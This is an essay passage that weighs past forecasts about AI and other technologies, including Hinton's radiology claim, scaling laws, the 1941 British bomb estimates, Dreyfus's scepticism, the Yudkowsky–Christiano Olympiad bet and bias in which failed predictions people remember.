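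In the autumn of 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. He named a method and a date, but left it unclear whether he meant better at reading scans or at the whole job.

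The ten years are now over. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, radiologists who used AI found at least as many cancers as those working without it, with 44% less reading work. But radiologists also choose which scan to do, discuss the results with other doctors and carry out procedures, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His account fits much of what happened, but it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if machines are about to do the whole job.

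### Agents in the workplace

Altman predicted that in 2025 the first AI agents might join the workforce and might materially change what companies produce. The first part came true. OpenAI and Anthropic both released agents early that year, and many programmers began to use them.

McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, provides some evidence about whether agents materially changed companies' output in 2025. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. If agents had materially changed output at most companies, we would expect some of that to show up in profits by the following summer.

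However, companies could produce more without earning more profit. If every company in an industry uses agents to do more work, competition may pass the benefit on to customers. The survey also relies on reports from managers, most of whom have no good way to separate the effect of AI from other changes that year. Altman's hedged prediction also didn't say how many companies would have to change. He was probably right if a handful is enough, but probably wrong if he meant companies in general.

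### Claims that came true

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published measurements of how language models improve as they get larger. They trained many models to predict the next word and measured the loss, the same error score that training tries to reduce. With enough data, it followed a simple formula:

*L* = (*c* / *N*)^0.076

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and *c* is a constant. Multiplying *N* by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a cut of about 16%. Kaplan and his colleagues expected this to continue well beyond the models they had trained. Others argued that larger models would also keep acquiring new abilities, although nobody could say exactly which abilities or how many would amount to general intelligence. Many researchers thought the gains would soon stop.

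The gains continued. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, it accurately predicted the final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Part of the method needed correcting, however. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that companies had been making their models too large and training them on too little text.

The claim did well without a definition of intelligence because it was about something researchers could measure, and each new model tested it again. If the loss had stopped falling, everyone would have seen it. But a falling loss shows only that the approach works for predicting text, and this formula, like Altman's, has no threshold for AGI.

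The fission bomb is a better example of people who knew how to build something that nobody had built. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists reported that a bomb was possible and would need about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that splits easily. They described how to separate it, estimated that a plant would cost £5 million, and thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

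Most of the British estimates were wrong. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, and the American project cost around $2 billion, a hundred times the British figure, though that paid for much more than one plant, including a second type of bomb. But the bomb worked, and its designers were so confident in it that they had never tested one like it.

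Physicists could be confident about building an atomic bomb because they had a theory that connected it to things they could measure. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. If each causes two, after 80 rounds there are 2⁸⁰ splits, enough to use up about half a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second. Physicists could measure the quantities behind this calculation in a laboratory before anyone had a bomb. Nobody has found a similar number for AI systems that must rise above one for general intelligence to appear.

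The project also had more than one way to build a bomb. In 1944 its scientists found that the simple design later used at Hiroshima would not work with plutonium, their other fuel. They switched to a much harder design that a few of them had been studying, and tested it successfully a year later.

People can understand the physics of a problem and have a clear goal, yet still misjudge how long it will take. In 1955, a few weeks before the Dartmouth organisers finished their proposal, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Physicists already understood fusion well, but there is still no fusion power station.

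### Sceptics

Claims that something can't be done should also be checked against what happened. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a paper for the think tank RAND that compared AI research to alchemy. Armstrong and colleagues think he was remarkably right about the AI of his day. He saw that early successes had led to grand claims and then to unexpected trouble, and he expected this pattern to continue. He also saw that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and that people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise things. But he had no background in AI, so it would have been reasonable in 1965 to trust the experts who disagreed with him.

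But Dreyfus went further and wrote that "the boundary may be near" for what computers could do, and that in the long run people would have to think about non-digital machines. Digital computers can now translate, recognise faces and win at chess. Armstrong and colleagues give him credit for saying that decent chess computers were a long way off. That seems generous, because Dreyfus lost to a chess computer in 1967, though it was no match for a strong player.

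A reader commenting on *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong's post about Dreyfus, argued that there was nothing to learn from Dreyfus because he always predicted failure. Suppose that 90 of 100 ambitious claims about AI fail. Someone who rejects them all will be right 90% of the time without knowing anything about computers. To show skill, a sceptic has to pick out some of the ten that succeed. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also given correct reasons. This is a good answer for 1965, since researchers could use those reasons to decide what to work on, but it doesn't make his later predictions more reliable.

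The readers also argued about whether "a computer will never do this" is testable. One counterexample refutes it, but no amount of waiting proves it. "A computer will do this one day" has the opposite problem. Either claim can be settled if it includes a deadline, such as "within ten years."

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made an unusually testable prediction. He said that when you push a table, the things on it move too, but no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering that question correctly. LeCun can and does still argue that text isn't enough for human-level intelligence, but he chose this example because he thought it was safe, so its failure is a reason to be less sure of the general claim.

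People inside the industry have underestimated AI too. In 2021 Alexander Wei, then a doctoral student, forecast that the best AI would score 30% on a benchmark of competition mathematics by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. A model from Google passed 50% on it in June 2022. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes Wei's account of his forecast, from his post announcing that an OpenAI model he had helped build had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

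### A disagreement about the Mathematical Olympiad

That medal settled an older dispute. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had been arguing about how suddenly AI would transform the world. They wanted something they could check within a few years, which was hard to find because their theories implied much the same about the near future. They chose the Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school pupils attempt six problems over two days.

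Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gives the forecasts. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by the 2025 contest at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Both of them thought it would probably not happen, so neither result could simply prove one of them right. Christiano worked out in advance how much credit each should get. If an AI won, Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability:

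16 / 8 = 2

If no AI won, Christiano would have done better, but only slightly:

92 / 84 ≈ 1.1

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the two models solved the same five. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

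Making the result this clear took a lot of work. Shortly before the contest, Christiano posted several hundred words of conditions on a betting market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The model had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, with no credit for partial solutions. Its developers had to choose the system beforehand, and they couldn't run it a hundred times and report the best attempt. Even then, Christiano noticed that Yudkowsky had talked about the ability existing by the end of 2025, while he himself had meant a system built before the contest. Christiano thought he would have put the probability at 10% for a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until December.

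People who bet on the same contest in other markets got different answers. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to "no" because both companies had used experimental models that the public couldn't try. The market *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* depended on whether an AI won either of two particular challenges, and traders were paying 99.9 cents for a "no" share that would be worth a dollar if the answer was no.

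Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and the wording of that forecast mattered even more. In 2024 a DeepMind system solved problem six, which only five pupils had managed and which DeepMind called the hardest in the contest. But Christiano had set a rule for identifying the hardest problem, to prevent later disputes. Under his rule, it was problem three that year, because problem three was about combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem six was about algebra. The system hadn't solved problem three, and it had taken up to three days to solve some of the others. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was problem six, which neither company's model solved. Christiano's forecast therefore held under his rule, although most people would say that an AI had solved the hardest problem.

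People also learned less about AI from the medal than they had hoped. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. The main advance was in reliability, since each model had only one chance to submit its proofs and made no mistakes in those five. Christiano had warned in 2022 that the question had little to do with his deeper disagreements with Yudkowsky. When the result came in, one reader admitted to having lost track of what those disagreements were.

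### Why famous failures are a biased sample

People still quote Simon on chess and Musk on driving because their predictions were embarrassing. A prediction that comes true soon seems obvious. Suppose 100 people claim to know how to build something and half are right. If we remember 40% of the failures and 5% of the successes, we will have 20 failures and two or three successes in mind, and conclude that nearly nine out of ten such claims are wrong.

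President Kennedy's promise in May 1961 to land a man on the moon before the end of the decade is one of the few successes that people remember. He had a clear goal and a date but no settled method. NASA didn't decide until 1962 to send a small landing craft down from a larger ship in orbit around the moon. If the landing had failed, the lack of a settled method when Kennedy made his promise would probably be the most famous detail of the story.

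The 95 dated predictions are a better sample than a list of anecdotes because Wang and Potter tried to find every prediction, though they could find only those that somebody had published and kept. Counting failures has another problem. Until an invention exists, every prediction of it whose date has passed must be wrong. On 16 December 1903, everyone who had predicted powered flight by an earlier date had been mistaken, and the Wright brothers flew the next day. A long list of failed dates is a good reason to distrust the next date, but it is a poor guide to how far away the invention is. Even the people building it may not know. Wilbur Wright later said he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years.
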